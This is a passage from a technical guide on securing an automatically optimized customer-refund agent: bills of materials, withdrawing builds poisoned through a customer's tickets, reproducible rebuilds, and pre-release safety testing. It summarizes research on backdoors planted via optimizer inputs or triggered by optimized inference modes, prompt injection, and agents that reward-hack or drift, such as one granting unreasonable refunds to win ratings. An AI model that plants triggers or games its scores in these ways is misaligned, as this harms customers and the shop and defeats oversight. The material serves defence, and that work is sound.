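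The tickets fit well among the datasets, since the guidance covers data for evaluation as well as training, including each dataset's hash, origin and sensitivity. But the guidance has no element for a prompt, an evaluator or a search log. A company could list a prompt under "other software tools and components", but a customer couldn't expect to find it there. The guidance also defines a build as a process that makes source code executable, which doesn't describe a search for better instructions.

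CycloneDX has more room for recording an automated search. Version 1.7, defined in Ecma International's *CycloneDX Bill of materials specification* (December 2025), has a field called "formulation" that records how something was made. According to Ecma International's *CycloneDX Bill of Materials Standard*, the field describes workflows, tasks and steps, such as those for training an AI model. It could also describe a search. Model cards, which describe a model's data and limitations, are less useful here because the schema allows them only for machine-learning models, according to the documentation for the software library SBoM.

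| Part of the refund build | G7 minimum elements | CycloneDX 1.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets and reference answers | Dataset, with hash and origin | Dataset |
| Hosted models | Model, with the hash marked unknown | Machine-learning model |
| Prompt | No specific element | A general file |
| Judge's instructions and scoring code | No specific element | General files |
| Search log and losing candidates | No specific element | "Formulation" can describe the steps and refer to the files |

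SPDX 3.0 has separate profiles for AI packages, datasets and builds. The tickets and run settings fit into these, but the shop would again have to decide where to put a judge's instructions.

CycloneDX has announced version 2.0 for autumn 2026, with approval by Ecma expected in December. The new version will distinguish an agent's declared behaviour, including the tools it may call and the actions that need human approval, from its observed behaviour. This would help someone compare the released refund agent with what the shop promised, but it would do less to explain why the search chose candidate A.

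In July 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA and 17 partner organizations updated the general rules for all software in *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026). The update adds component hashes and the author's signature but no elements specific to AI. According to the document, a signature shows only that the list arrived as its author created it, and checking accuracy and completeness takes other methods. SBOM authors should also distinguish information they don't know from information they are withholding. That distinction matters if a vendor sells the shop a ready-made refund agent, because a vendor that doesn't know which tickets shaped its agent has a bigger problem than one that refuses to show them.

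For now, the shop can use a standard bill of materials for its packages, models and datasets, and link it to a fuller build record of its own. The bill of materials will help when the next LiteLLM advisory appears, but only the build record can help when a customer is the source of the problem.

### Withdrawing a poisoned build

If the shop discovers in September that customer 8841 is a fraudster, it first has to find every build that the customer's tickets could have influenced, including builds that never used them directly. Deleting the tickets would not be enough, because a rule that the optimizer learned from them can outlast them.

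| Build | Used tickets from customer 8841 | Other inputs | Affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | No | Handwritten prompt | No |
| June | Yes | May's prompt | Yes |
| July | No | June's prompt | Yes |
| August | No | Handwritten prompt; a reply-writing skill from June | Yes |

A search of the ticket lists alone would find only June. To find the others, the shop follows the "starts from" and "tools offered" entries forward from June and repeats this for each build it finds. The search should also include judges, because if a poisoned build tuned a judge, every later build that used that judge belongs on the list.

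The August agent is in service, so the shop should stop using it and return to May's agent while it investigates. May's agent needs a quick check first, because it is clean only with respect to this customer and its model may have changed since May.

The shop then needs to revoke the three affected builds. Their signatures still pass verification because nobody changed the files. Cancelling the signing key would also invalidate the signature on May's clean build, so it makes sense only if somebody stole the key. The shop should instead publish a signed list of withdrawn hashes, and the machines that run the agent should check the list before loading a pipeline and at regular intervals afterwards. SLSA recommends that published attestations never change, so the shop should keep the old ones as evidence and record the withdrawal as a new entry.

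A machine that can't reach the list of withdrawn agents might keep running one. Approvals that expire are safer. If each release needs a fresh signature every week, a machine that has lost contact stops accepting the old agent within seven days. But a fault in the signing system can then take a good agent out of service.

The shop then removes what the affected builds left behind. It withdraws June's reply-writing skill, empties the caches of model replies and deletes any saved prompt an engineer might start from. It also has to set aside the traces that the June, July and August agents produced while serving customers, because they could be counted as new evidence for the suspect rules in the next build.

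Finally, the shop rebuilds from the last clean state, which is May's prompt and a ticket set without customer 8841's tickets. It needs only one new search, since nobody will use the June or July agents again. The new search may not find the prompt that a June build without those tickets would have found.

This procedure is deliberately cautious. The customer's tickets may have had no effect on any of the three agents. A shop with a complete record could try to prove that, but searches require so few resources that it would seldom be worth the effort. When a build feeds dozens of other teams' agents, it may be better to suspend the suspect skill, test the agents without it and withdraw only those that fail.

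### Keeping records while deleting personal data

A build record is most useful when the shop keeps every file it refers to. Gertler and colleagues point out that an auditor can verify a hash only if the original file still exists. But the tickets contain names, addresses and complaints, and laws such as the EU's data protection regulation give customers a right to have their data deleted in many circumstances. The shop may have to erase some tickets, so a log that nobody can alter is a bad place to store them.

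The usual solution is to keep personal data out of the log. The chained log contains only hashes and source numbers, and the tickets are in a separate store. Each customer's tickets are encrypted under a different key. To erase a customer's data, the shop destroys that customer's key and the record linking the source number to a name. The chain remains intact because none of its entries has changed.

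However, an ordinary hash isn't always anonymous. Anyone with a list of a million email addresses can hash them all and look for a match, and a short message such as "Mug arrived broken" is easy to guess. The shop should add a long random value to each ticket before hashing it, store that value with the encrypted ticket and destroy both together. Once they are destroyed, nobody can use the hash to check a guess.

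The search may have copied the customer's message into the pipeline's prompt as a worked example. If so, destroying the key won't remove that copy, and the shop needs a new build. The shop can avoid this by replacing names and order numbers in the tickets before the search begins, but it then has to hash the edited tickets, since those are the ones the search used.

Erasure also weakens security. After deleting the ticket's text, the shop can still show that source 8841 contributed to the June build and which later builds depended on it. But it can no longer read the ticket to see what the customer was trying to teach the agent, or run the same build again. A fraudster could exploit this by filing tickets in March and asking for their deletion in August.

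EU law lets a company keep data it needs for legal claims, but this helps only if the shop suspects fraud before it deletes anything. When a deletion request arrives, the shop can use the build record to check whether the customer's tickets went into any agent still in service. If they did, an employee can read them once and, if they look suspicious, ask a lawyer whether the shop may keep them. For everyone else, the shop could set a simpler, fixed limit and delete ticket text three months after it retires the last agent that depended on it, or sooner if the customer has a right to earlier deletion. But if each monthly build starts from the previous month's prompt, the chain of dependence never ends, so the shop would also need to start again from a handwritten prompt once or twice a year.

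## Rebuilding a pipeline to check it

The signed record of the June build lists its tickets, models and scores, but it can't prove that the search machine used them as listed. Someone could check by repeating the build and comparing the results, as many developers of ordinary software already do.

### What an identical rebuild establishes

According to Reproducible Builds' *Definitions*, a build is reproducible if anyone with the same source code, build environment and instructions can recreate bit-for-bit identical copies of the specified output. People normally compare the copies by their hashes.

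If malware on one build machine adds a backdoor to a program, a volunteer who builds the same source on a clean machine gets a file with a different hash, which exposes the change. To hide it, the attacker would have to make an identical change on every machine used for comparison. The Apache Software Foundation therefore recommends comparing builds from independently managed infrastructure.

A rebuild could have exposed the March LiteLLM packages, because the source code on GitHub was clean. But a mismatch often has an innocent cause, such as a build date stored in the file. *No Snake Oil* (Dietrich and White, 2026) studied 12,180 popular releases from PyPI. Of the packages that two automated tools rebuilt, only 15.4% and 19.1% matched the published files byte for byte. A third tool, which ignores harmless differences, accepted 60.2% and 78.9% of the rebuilds that used equivalent source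 code.

Whether a build can be reproduced depends largely on how much effort developers put into making it reproducible. A February report from Reproducible Builds (2026) cites a study in which only 2.7% of buildable Docker images were reproducible by default. It also cites a rate of over 90% for Nix, a package system designed for repeatable builds. Since May, Debian has kept new packages out of its next release if they can't be reproduced, according to its *bits from the release team* (2026).

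### Why a repeated search gives a different pipeline

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of one), then usually draws one at random. The temperature setting controls how random the draw is, and at 0 the model should always take the most likely token. The June optimizer ran at temperature 1, so it would probably write different prompts if run again. A fixed random seed can help, but *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) warns that it doesn't guarantee an exact repeat on a remote service or even a local machine.

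Temperature 0 doesn't solve the problem either. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order of additions can change a sum. Adding $10^{20}$ to 0.1 and then subtracting $10^{20}$ gives 0, but subtracting $10^{20}$ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A server processes several customers' requests together, and the size of this batch affects the order in which the processor adds numbers. The shop's answer can therefore depend on how busy the server is.

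*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, identifies this as the main reason hosted models vary at temperature 0. In one test, a large Qwen model answered the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times and produced 80 different answers. They were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the company replaced the model's kernels, the small programs that do its arithmetic, with "batch-invariant" ones that add in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

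Thinking Machines found that parallel execution hardly matters when a model generates text, although people often blame it because processor cores can finish in an unpredictable order. It can matter in the search program, though. If the program tests many tickets at once and lists failures as they arrive, the optimizer may read the same failures in a different order and write a different rule. Sorting the failures by ticket number prevents this.

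Hosted models also change, and providers eventually retire them. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a recorder for agent runs, treats running the same prompt a month later as a new experiment. Ordinary software has a similar problem. A July report from Reproducible Builds (2026) describes an attempt to rebuild 18,904 versions of Android apps that the F-Droid app store had once reproduced exactly. Only 83% could still be built, and most of the rest failed because dependencies had disappeared. Of the versions that did build, 94% came out identical. A retired model is also a missing dependency, and the shop can't keep its own copy.

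A search magnifies small differences. If each of the 4,800 agent runs had just a 0.1% chance of coming out differently, the chance of repeating them all would be

$$0.999^{4800} \approx 0.008$$

or less than 1%. One changed decision can alter what the optimizer reads next, and with it every later candidate.

### The cost of making a model repeat itself

*Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) defines inference as deterministic if, with a fixed model and setup, the same prompt and random seed always produce identical logits, the raw scores from which the model's software chooses each token.

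They tested the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for running models, in four configurations. Three of the four passed every test with a Llama model, but with a Gemma model all four produced some mismatches in every kind of test, including when the software split a long prompt into pieces of different sizes. A mismatch in the logits can change the text, but doesn't always. Their own program, Vosti, passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven models, although it can't yet divide a model among several processors.

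Estimates of the slowdown from deterministic inference vary widely, partly because researchers used different models and hardware. In the test by Thinking Machines, 1,000 short replies took 42 seconds instead of 26. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that throughput fell by 56% when only one of 11 simultaneous requests needed a deterministic answer, because the whole batch had to use the slower kernels. In *CoRun*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) found losses of up to 74% with batch-invariant kernels. Their alternative keeps most of the fast kernels and pads batches to a fixed size, which raised throughput by 15% to 324% over the batch-invariant method. *EigenAI* (2026) measured only about 1.8% more delay with custom kernels on fixed hardware.

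The shop could afford even the largest of these losses for a monthly build, since a $48 search would cost about $185 if costs rose in proportion. The bigger obstacle is that the shop rents its models and can't change how the provider runs them. It would have to switch to open-weight models, which anyone can download, and run them on its own machines. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) found that a local model with a fixed seed repeated its output exactly when it handled one request at a time. At ten seconds each, 4,800 runs done this way would take about 13 hours.

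The shop could then ask an independent party to repeat the search and compare hashes, as in ordinary software. But CoRun's guarantee doesn't cover different hardware or kernel versions, so the second party would need the same kind of processor and the same software. Any malware in that software would affect both builds. Qin and colleagues also point out that a deterministic system can be consistently wrong.

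### Five levels of checking

With hosted models, the shop can't expect an identical rebuild, but it can still check the build in five ways, listed from least to most work.

1. **Verify the hashes.** The shop compares the pipeline, tickets and scores with the signed build record.
2. **Recompute the winner.** A separate script adds up the recorded scores for each ticket and applies the selection rule.
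3. **Replay the search.** A clean copy of the search program repeats the run, using recorded model replies instead of calling the models.
4. **Rerun the search live.** The program calls the models again, and the shop compares the new pipeline's behaviour with that of the released one.
5. **Rebuild with a change.** The shop uses a different optimizer model or a separate set of tickets.

| Check | Altered output | Altered scores | Poisoned tasks | Compromised optimizer |
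|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verify the hashes | Yes, if someone altered it after signing | Only if someone altered them after signing | Only if someone swapped tickets after signing | No |
| Recompute the winner | Yes, if the released candidate didn't win | Yes, if the totals don't match the scores for each ticket | No | No |
| Replay the search | Yes | Yes, if code calculates the scores | No | The program, but not the model |
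| Rerun the search live | Only if behaviour clearly changes | Only if the wrong winner behaves differently | No | Perhaps the program, but not the model |
| Rebuild with a change | Only if behaviour clearly changes | Only if the wrong winner behaves differently | Sometimes, with separate tickets | Sometimes, with a different model |

If ten independent parties rebuilt the June agent and got identical prompts, they would have good evidence that no single machine had tampered with it. But a rule planted through a customer's tickets would appear in all ten rebuilds, because each would use the same poisoned tickets.

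Live reruns can also mislead the shop, because a planted rule may not enter every build. At the 80% rate that Lin and colleagues eventually reached with SkillOpt, three reruns would all contain the rule about half the time, and the shop might take their agreement as a sign that the rule was legitimate. At their earlier rate of 40%, a rerun would usually lack a planted rule found in the released pipeline, and the shop might blame the build machine instead of the tickets.

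### Replaying the search from recorded replies

Replay removes the least predictable part of the search, because it uses stored replies instead of running the models. The method in *The Log is the Agent* (2026) stores each model reply under a hash of the entire request, including the messages, the model's name and the tool definitions. During a replay, the program hashes each request and looks up the stored reply.

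Suppose malware raised candidate B's total from 71 to 75 during the search. When a clean copy of the program replays the run, it calculates 71 and puts that number in its next request to the optimizer. The recorded request contains 75, so the hashes differ and the lookup fails, which shows the shop where the two runs diverged.

The replay should stop when a request doesn't match the record. *Replayable Financial Agents* recommends an explicit rule for such requests. If the program called the live model instead, the run could continue without anyone noticing the mismatch.

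A request's hash doesn't identify which recorded reply to return when the search sends the same request twice, for example to get two different drafts from the optimizer. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) numbers the calls at each step, so the third call gets the third recorded reply. It doesn't handle parallel tool calls, and it misses changes in order that leave the number of calls the same. The shop could avoid both problems by storing each reply under the request's hash, candidate, ticket and attempt number.

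Chawla and Koul recorded six short agent failures, including a refund whose amount came from an order number. They replayed the set 20 times with identical results and no model calls, and a full pass took 3.5 milliseconds. Since they used simulated models, the test shows that replay can repeat a recorded run but provides little evidence about problems with recording a real hosted model.

Their experiment also shows why the shop should replay as little as possible from the record. They made 192 small changes to the tools that guard against the six failures. When every result came from the record, including the tools' own, the tests caught none of the changes because the tools never ran. When the tools ran live, the tests caught 51. Another 110 changes had no effect on the tools' decisions for the recorded inputs. The refund build should therefore take only the model replies from the record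 and rerun the code that compares decisions and picks the winner.

A replay can't show whether those replies are genuine, so the shop still needs to compare them with the model gateway's hashes.

### Comparing live reruns

Suppose the shop reruns the June search and gets a new pipeline. The released pipeline solves 74 of 100 tickets, and the new one solves 66 of a different 100. The standard error of the difference is

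$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{0.74 \times 0.26}{100} + \frac{0.66 \times 0.34}{100}} \approx 0.065$$

or 6.5 percentage points. The eight-point gap is about 1.2 standard errors. Two equally good pipelines would differ by at least that much about one time in five, so the gap is weak evidence of tampering.

The shop would learn more by testing both pipelines on the same tickets. If 12 tickets were solved only by the released pipeline and four only by the new one, the standard error would fall to 3.9 points and the gap would be about two standard errors.

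But even a gap of five standard errors would show only that the pipelines differ, which is also true of pipelines from honest searches. The shop needs to rerun the search several times and compare the pipelines on something an attacker would care about, such as the share of forbidden refunds each one pays.

If the released pipeline came from the same process as $k$ reruns, and there are no ties, the chance that it is the most generous of them all is

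$$\frac{1}{k+1}$$

With four reruns this is 20%, which is no more convincing than the eight-point gap. Reducing it to 5% takes 19 reruns, or about $912 at $48 each. The comparison also requires the original models, because if the provider has updated one of them since June, the update could explain the difference.

### Thompson's compiler and Wheeler's test

Checks that rely on the same software as the original build can fail if that software is corrupt. *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) gives the classic example. Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, changed a C compiler so that whenever it compiled Unix's login program, it added a secret password that would let him log in as any user.

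Anyone who read the compiler's source code could have spotted this, so Thompson added a second change. The C compiler was written in C, and developers used the existing version to compile the next one. Thompson's compiler recognised its own source code and inserted both changes into the new version. He could then delete them from the source, and every compiler that developers built from it in the usual way would still contain them.

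Reproducible builds alone don't expose this attack, because everyone who uses the corrupt compiler gets the same corrupt result.

The refund build can have a similar problem, because the July search starts from June's prompt and can inherit a planted rule from it. An employee can at least read that prompt. The optimizer model is more like Thompson's compiler, because nobody can find a hidden tendency to write generous refund rules by inspecting its weights.

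Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, developed a way to detect Thompson's attack. Let $A$ be the suspect compiler, $s$ its source code and $T$ an unrelated compiler. If the developers say the compiler compiled its own source to produce $A$, the test has three steps.

1. Use $T$ to compile $s$. Call the result $B_1$.
2. Use $B_1$ to compile $s$ again. Call the result $B_2$.
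3. Check whether $B_2$ and $A$ are identical.

$B_1$ will almost certainly differ from $A$, because different compilers translate the same program in different ways. But if $A$ was built faithfully from $s$, both implement $s$, so they should produce the same output from the same source, and $B_2$ should match $A$ exactly. If $A$ contains a hidden change that $T$ doesn't reproduce, $B_2$ and $A$ will differ.

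Wheeler proved that a match means the compiler corresponds to its source code, under certain assumptions. He demonstrated the test on four compilers, including the large and widely used GCC and a small one with a deliberate backdoor. $T$ can be slow or contain malicious code, as long as that code doesn't affect the test. A match doesn't show that the source code is safe, so somebody still has to read it.

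### When two honest optimizers disagree

Wheeler's test requires a deterministic compiler and source code that specifies what the compiled program should do, and the refund search has neither. Suppose two honest optimizer models work from the same 100 tickets. One writes, "Refuse refunds requested more than 30 days after delivery unless the item arrived damaged." The other writes, "Check the delivery date first. After 30 days, pay only for damage on arrival." Both rules lead to the same decisions, but their hashes differ.

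Running a second stage wouldn't make the two prompts match. Wheeler's two compilers produce the same output at the second stage because they were built from the same source code. The tickets leave much more unspecified. If none of them involves a parcel lost in the post, one optimizer might write a rule to pay such claims and the other a rule to refuse them.

The shop could compare decisions instead of text, but Wheeler's proof would no longer apply. This is because the compiler test needs to check only one input, the compiler's source code, while customers can send a refund agent anything, including a secret trigger that the shop never tries.

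Using different optimizers also gives little protection against poisoned tickets. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson that Wheeler discusses, programs written by different people for the same task tended to fail on the same inputs. Wheeler argues that this doesn't undermine the compiler test, because two unrelated compilers are extremely unlikely to contain the same backdoor by accident. But in the refund build, both optimizers read the same poisoned tickets. PoisonedEvolution worked on all six optimizer models in the SkillClaw tests, so two models could easily agree on a planted rule.

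The shop should therefore change one thing at a time, because if it changes both the optimizer model and the tickets, it won't know which caused a difference. To check the model, it rebuilds the pipeline with a different model and the same tickets. To check the tickets, it keeps the model and either uses tickets from a separate source or leaves out one source at a time.

Wheeler's approach works better for the ordinary code in the search. Two people can write separate programs to calculate the scores from the saved decisions, and any difference between the totals means at least one program is wrong or someone has tampered with it. Wheeler also suggests using a secret compiler for the test, since an attacker would struggle to corrupt it. The shop could likewise keep its choice of second optimizer secret.

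A second optimizer can help an employee decide what to read, although it can't prove that the released agent is clean. Suppose the shop gives 1,000 old requests to the released agent and to an agent from the second optimizer, and they disagree on 150. If both agents were equally likely to grant a refund, the released agent would grant one in about 75 of those cases, with a standard error of about six. If it granted 95, the employee should read those cases and look for the rule behind them. The rule might be a generous reading of the refund policy, produced by an optimizer that hasn't been compromised.

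## Testing the finished pipeline before release

Besides rebuilding a pipeline to check how it was made, the shop has to test what the finished pipeline does, because a search can make an agent less safe even when nobody has tampered with it.

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao and colleagues ran AFlow for 20 rounds on ordinary programming problems, with Qwen2.5-72B as the model. The search started from a single step that wrote an answer, and it raised validation accuracy from 81.6% to 93.3%. They gave the old and new workflows 160 requests for malicious code. Refusals fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and the attack success rate (here, the share of requests for which the agent produced the harmful code) rose from 54.4% to 83.1%.

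The new workflow looked harmless. It prompted the model for three separate answers, and an "ensemble" step selected one. Shao and colleagues blame this step. In their example, a request for a spam program produced three harmful answers. Two only printed a message about contacting the attacker's server, while the third contained code to contact it. The ensemble step selected the third because it followed the request most completely, which is a sensible criterion for legitimate requests.

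Simple arithmetic suggests a second reason. If each of three attempts independently refused 36.3% of the time, all three would refuse only

$$0.363^3 \approx 0.048$$

or 4.8% of the time, close to the observed 5.6%. A step that prefers any answer to a refusal could therefore cause most of the drop in refusals. But the tests ran at a temperature of 0.1, which makes repeated attempts similar, so the close match may be partly luck.

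Telling the ensemble step to avoid unsafe answers raised refusals to only 13.1%. Attack success fell to 77.5%, a difference of nine requests, which could be due to chance.

Another of their experiments tested a simulated customer-service agent, similar to the refund agent, that learned from its own conversations for 100 rounds. Its behaviour was stable until about round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. Shortly before, it had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and concluded that refunds lead to high ratings.

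### Why a drop in safety doesn't prove poisoning

Learning from harmless tasks can also make agents easier to attack. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let agents built on seven models learn from harmless web and household tasks. Attack success then rose for every model on all three safety benchmarks. On one benchmark, GPT-4o's rate rose from 37% to 51% when it learned as it worked. The rate was 38% when the researchers replaced the lessons with extra instructions of the same length, so the content of the lessons caused the rise. Most of the lessons described how to complete a task, and few covered when to stop.

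The June refund agent could pay more forbidden refunds than the handwritten prompt it started from even if nobody had tampered with the search. Under its threat model, the shop therefore compares the agent with one built without the suspect tickets.

*EvoSkill Injection* (2026) compares agents in a clean setting and after an attack. AutoSkill's rate of harmful responses rose from 6.5% to 19.2%. A poisoned agent can also refuse more often while becoming more harmful. In ExpeL, another system, harmful responses rose from 8.8% to 15.2% and explicit refusals rose from 16.2% to 51.0%.

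A poisoned agent can also show no drop, as BadEvolve's tiny effect on clean accuracy suggests. The shop should hold back an unsafe agent whatever caused the drop, but the repair depends on the cause. If an agent built from trusted tickets has the same fault, deleting suspicious tickets won't help, and the shop has to change what the evaluator measures.

### A small test of DSPy's optimizers

In June 2026, Ahamed tested whether tuning an agent for accuracy makes it easier to hijack (*Does DSPy prompt optimization weaken adversarial robustness?*). Ahamed, co-founder of a company that builds AI for cybersecurity, used AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides hostile instructions in the material an agent reads. The test was very small, with five user tasks, one hidden goal, two kinds of attack and one model, GPT-4o mini.

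An apparent ranking of DSPy's optimizers disappeared when Ahamed repeated the test with two more random seeds. BootstrapFewShot was ahead of MIPROv2 and GEPA in the first run, but after the repeats it resisted an average of 60% of attempts on the harder attack, compared with 73% for the other two.

Other results held up over the three seeds. On the simpler attack, BootstrapFewShot raised the share of user tasks completed from zero to 60%, and the agent still resisted every attempt. On the harder attack, the agents from all three optimizers resisted a smaller share of attempts than the original agent, which resisted 80%. With five tasks, however, the difference between 80% and 60% is a single task per seed. Ahamed calls the trend suggestive and plans a larger test.

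The original agent is also a poor baseline because it completed none of the user tasks. An agent that can't use its tools properly is hard to trick into misusing them. *INFUSE* (2026) warns of a similarly misleading result in a larger benchmark, where Claude Sonnet 4.6's attack success rate was only 3.2% because a spending limit had cut its runs short.

Peer-reviewed work on the question is scarce. Boateng, Johnson and colleagues (2026) argue in *SAPO*, an ACM conference paper, that prompts tuned only for accuracy can become vulnerable to hostile inputs. Their system scores candidates on security as well as accuracy and favours those above a minimum. It achieved perfect security scores on HarmBench and beat single-goal methods by at least 2.6% on overall accuracy. But HarmBench tests openly harmful requests, so a perfect score provides little evidence about hidden instructions or backdoors.

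Other results also suggest that a search can improve security when it measures security. In *SecureForge* (2026), GEPA reduced weaknesses in generated code significantly more than MIPRO did. *Securing Multi-Agent GIS Systems* (2026) had less room for improvement because its original prompts already resisted most attacks. DSPy sometimes made its agents slightly worse by leading them to engage with weak attacks that they could have ignored.

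### The order of the tests

The shop should review the text before it runs the final tests, because every edit produces a new pipeline.

1. Fix the models, serving software, tools and permissions that the released agent will use.
2. Compare the finished pipeline with the one the search started from, and review every addition.
3. Remove anything suspicious, then check on the development tickets that the agent still works.
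4. Run the starting pipeline, the finished pipeline and the agent now in service on the same safety and injection tests.
5. If the finished pipeline fails, change it and start again from step 2, with new test tickets.

The safety tests should include valid refund requests as well as invalid ones, or an agent that refuses every request will pass. The starting pipeline also has to handle a reasonable share of the valid requests. If it can't, the agent now in service is a better baseline.

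Suppose the shop writes 300 requests that the policy forbids. The starting pipeline pays six of them and the finished one pays 18. Both pipelines pay three of the same requests, so three are paid only by the starting pipeline and 15 only by the finished one. The gap is four percentage points, and the ticket-by-ticket formula used earlier for candidates A and B gives a standard error of 1.4 points. The gap is nearly three standard errors, which is good evidence that the search made the agent worse, so the shop shouldn't release it.

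To test for injection, the shop needs both fixed tests, which allow a fair comparison between versions, and adaptive tests, in which the attacker learns from failure. *AutoDojo* (2026) uses a language model to rewrite the hidden instruction repeatedly. Its attacks succeeded between 24.9% and 28.0% of the time, depending on which model did the rewriting. Telling the attacker which individual tasks an attempt had succeeded on raised the success rate on travel tasks from 8.6% to 15.7%. A test report should therefore state how much the simulated attacker was told.

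Fixed tests can make an agent look much safer than it is. Shamsi and colleagues (2026) used DSPy's optimizers to search for dangerous prompts and raised one small model's average danger score from 0.09 to 0.79 on a scale from 0 to 1.

An adaptive test may find nothing because the test itself failed. In *RAISED* (2026), an attack program got no signal about which of its attempts were more promising, so it could not improve them. *RAISED* does not count those runs as evidence of robustness. The shop can check its own attack program by first running it against a deliberately weak agent.

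### Reviewing each added instruction

Reading the finished prompt can reveal whether it tells the model to exploit a flaw in the score. Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, ran GEPA on three tasks whose scores had a known loophole. In one, the model scored well by agreeing with users' delusions, but only if the users' past conversations showed they trusted AI. When an optimized prompt made the model exploit a loophole often, the prompt usually described the exploit in plain words.

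The researchers then had a language model delete the passages that described the exploit. The model exploited the loopholes less often and performed better on the intended task.

But the model that did the deleting had been told which exploit to look for. When the reviewing models were told only to flag anything suspicious, they sometimes flagged behaviour the researchers wanted. In most runs, the researchers had also told the optimizer to look for exploits, although Biddulph and Carroll found signs that prompts were easier to monitor even without that instruction.

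A model reviewer can also miss problems that people notice. Among 15 prompts from the task about delusions, two people each identified 11 that described the exploit, while the model identified eight. The three it missed tied the agreement to the topic or tone of the user's belief instead of to the user's trust in AI. At the shop, a model told to look for generosity towards customers who threaten a complaint might overlook a rule that favours buyers of kitchenware. Models also miss harmful lessons that an optimizer has rewritten in ordinary language, so an employee should make the final decision.

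For each addition, the employee can ask which clause of the refund policy it applies, which tickets it came from and what would happen without it. An instruction like "Ask for the order number first" is easy to justify, but the shop should remove one that isn't, such as "Treat customers who mention the spring catalogue as verified", even if nobody can show that it does harm.

Biddulph and Carroll also shortened prompts by removing segments and keeping the versions with the best balance of length and score. This often cut a prompt substantially without lowering its score, which leaves a reviewer less to read. But shortening works only against planted rules that don't raise the score, and the same limit applies to requiring every new instruction to show a benefit. The shortened prompts in the experiment still contained the exploits.

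Review can also miss bad behaviour that a prompt causes without describing it, as a few prompts did. It also misses bad behaviour that the model already shows without being told to, because the search doesn't need to add an instruction for it. If the shop's model already gives in to threats, for example, only the tests can reveal this.

### Use the model and software that customers will use

Changing the software that runs a model can expose behaviour that earlier tests missed. In *Trusted Weights, Treacherous Optimizations?*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a backdoor that works only when the input contains a trigger word and the model is running in an optimized mode, which most companies use to save time and money. Optimized modes round numbers slightly differently, and the attack amplifies those differences inside the model until they change the answer.

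In tests of seven open-weight models on yes-or-no decisions, including medical treatment and tool use, attacks succeeded an average of 85.1% of the time with PyTorch Inductor, which rewrites the model's calculations into faster ones. The average was 61.7% with CUDA Graphs, which reduces delays in starting work on the graphics processor, and 95.4% with INT8 quantization, which stores numbers less precisely. Attacks prepared for Inductor still worked 55.3% of the time on vLLM. In the unoptimized mode, the models usually answered correctly even when the trigger was present, so someone who tested only that mode could miss the backdoor even after guessing the trigger.

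This attack requires control of the model's weights, which a customer filing tickets doesn't have. The risk matters if the shop downloads an open-weight model, perhaps to make its searches repeatable. If the shop tested the agent in a slow deterministic mode and then served customers in a fast one, it would create the gap that the attack exploits.

Training the later layers of the model on a small trusted dataset cut the backdoor's average success rate to 0.6%. Running the model at higher precision made the backdoor much easier to notice in the unoptimized mode but left the success rate at 77.1%. A company that rents its model can do neither, but it can run its tests through the service its customers will use, with the same model version and settings, and repeat them when the provider announces a change.

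### What 300 successful trials establish

Suppose the agent refuses all 300 forbidden requests in a new test. If its true failure rate on such requests is $p$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.010$$

The shop can therefore be fairly confident that the agent wrongly pays no more than about 1% of requests like those tested. If 1,000 such requests arrive each month, there could still be up to about ten wrong payments a month. Lowering the bound to 0.1% would take about 3,000 trials without a failure.

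The calculation is valid only if the trials are independent. If the shop wrote 30 requests and had a model rephrase each one ten times, the agent might treat all ten versions of a request alike. In the worst case, the test would count as only 30 trials, and the upper bound would be 9.5%.

A pass also means less after repeated attempts. A pipeline that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing the test by luck. If the shop tests ten such pipelines with separate sets of requests, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%, so the record should include every pipeline the shop tested, not just the one that passed.

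None of this covers a trigger that the shop never tried. If a share $s$ of the test requests contains the trigger, and the backdoor works a fraction $a$ of the time when it does, the chance of seeing no backdoor failure is

$$(1 - sa)^n$$

If $s$ is zero, this chance is 1, whether the shop runs 300 trials or three million.

### Searching for a trigger

Searching for triggers by blind guessing becomes too expensive once a trigger can be two words long. At $48 for 4,800 runs, each run costs about a cent, so trying 20,000 common words one at a time would cost about $200. Trying every ordered pair of those words would cost about $4 million.

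The shop can narrow the search because it knows where a planted rule could have come from. In an attack like BadEvolve, the trigger appears in the poisoned tasks, so it should appear somewhere in the shop's 100 tickets. Suppose those tickets contain 3,000 distinct words and short phrases. The shop could add each one to an ordinary forbidden request and see whether the agent changes its decision. If the backdoor works 80% of the time, testing each phrase twice would catch it 96% of the time, for about $60 in total.

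This defence is a proposal and has not been tested. Many phrases, such as "arrived broken", change the decision for good reasons, so an employee has to read the results. The search would miss triggers that consist of a writing style or a combination of words far apart, and triggers that came from a tool or the model's weights instead of the tickets.

The reviewer can also write a test for every "if" in the pipeline's prompt, skills and code. The condition that triggers a backdoor planted through the search often has to appear there, because the agent would otherwise have no reason to act on it. For the rule about the spring catalogue, the reviewer would send a forbidden request that mentions the catalogue, then the same request without it. Worked examples need similar tests, since the agent can learn a condition from them even when they don't state it.

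If these searches find nothing, the shop has ruled out the triggers it tried. It should list them in the release record so that the next reviewer can try others.

### What permissions can still contain

Limits on the agent's actions apply even if every test misses the backdoor. *IterInject* (2026) reports AgentDojo results for one DeepSeek model in which restricting the available tools cut the success rate of the benchmark's standard injections from 32.9% to 0.4%. Marking the boundaries of untrusted text cut it only to 15.3%.

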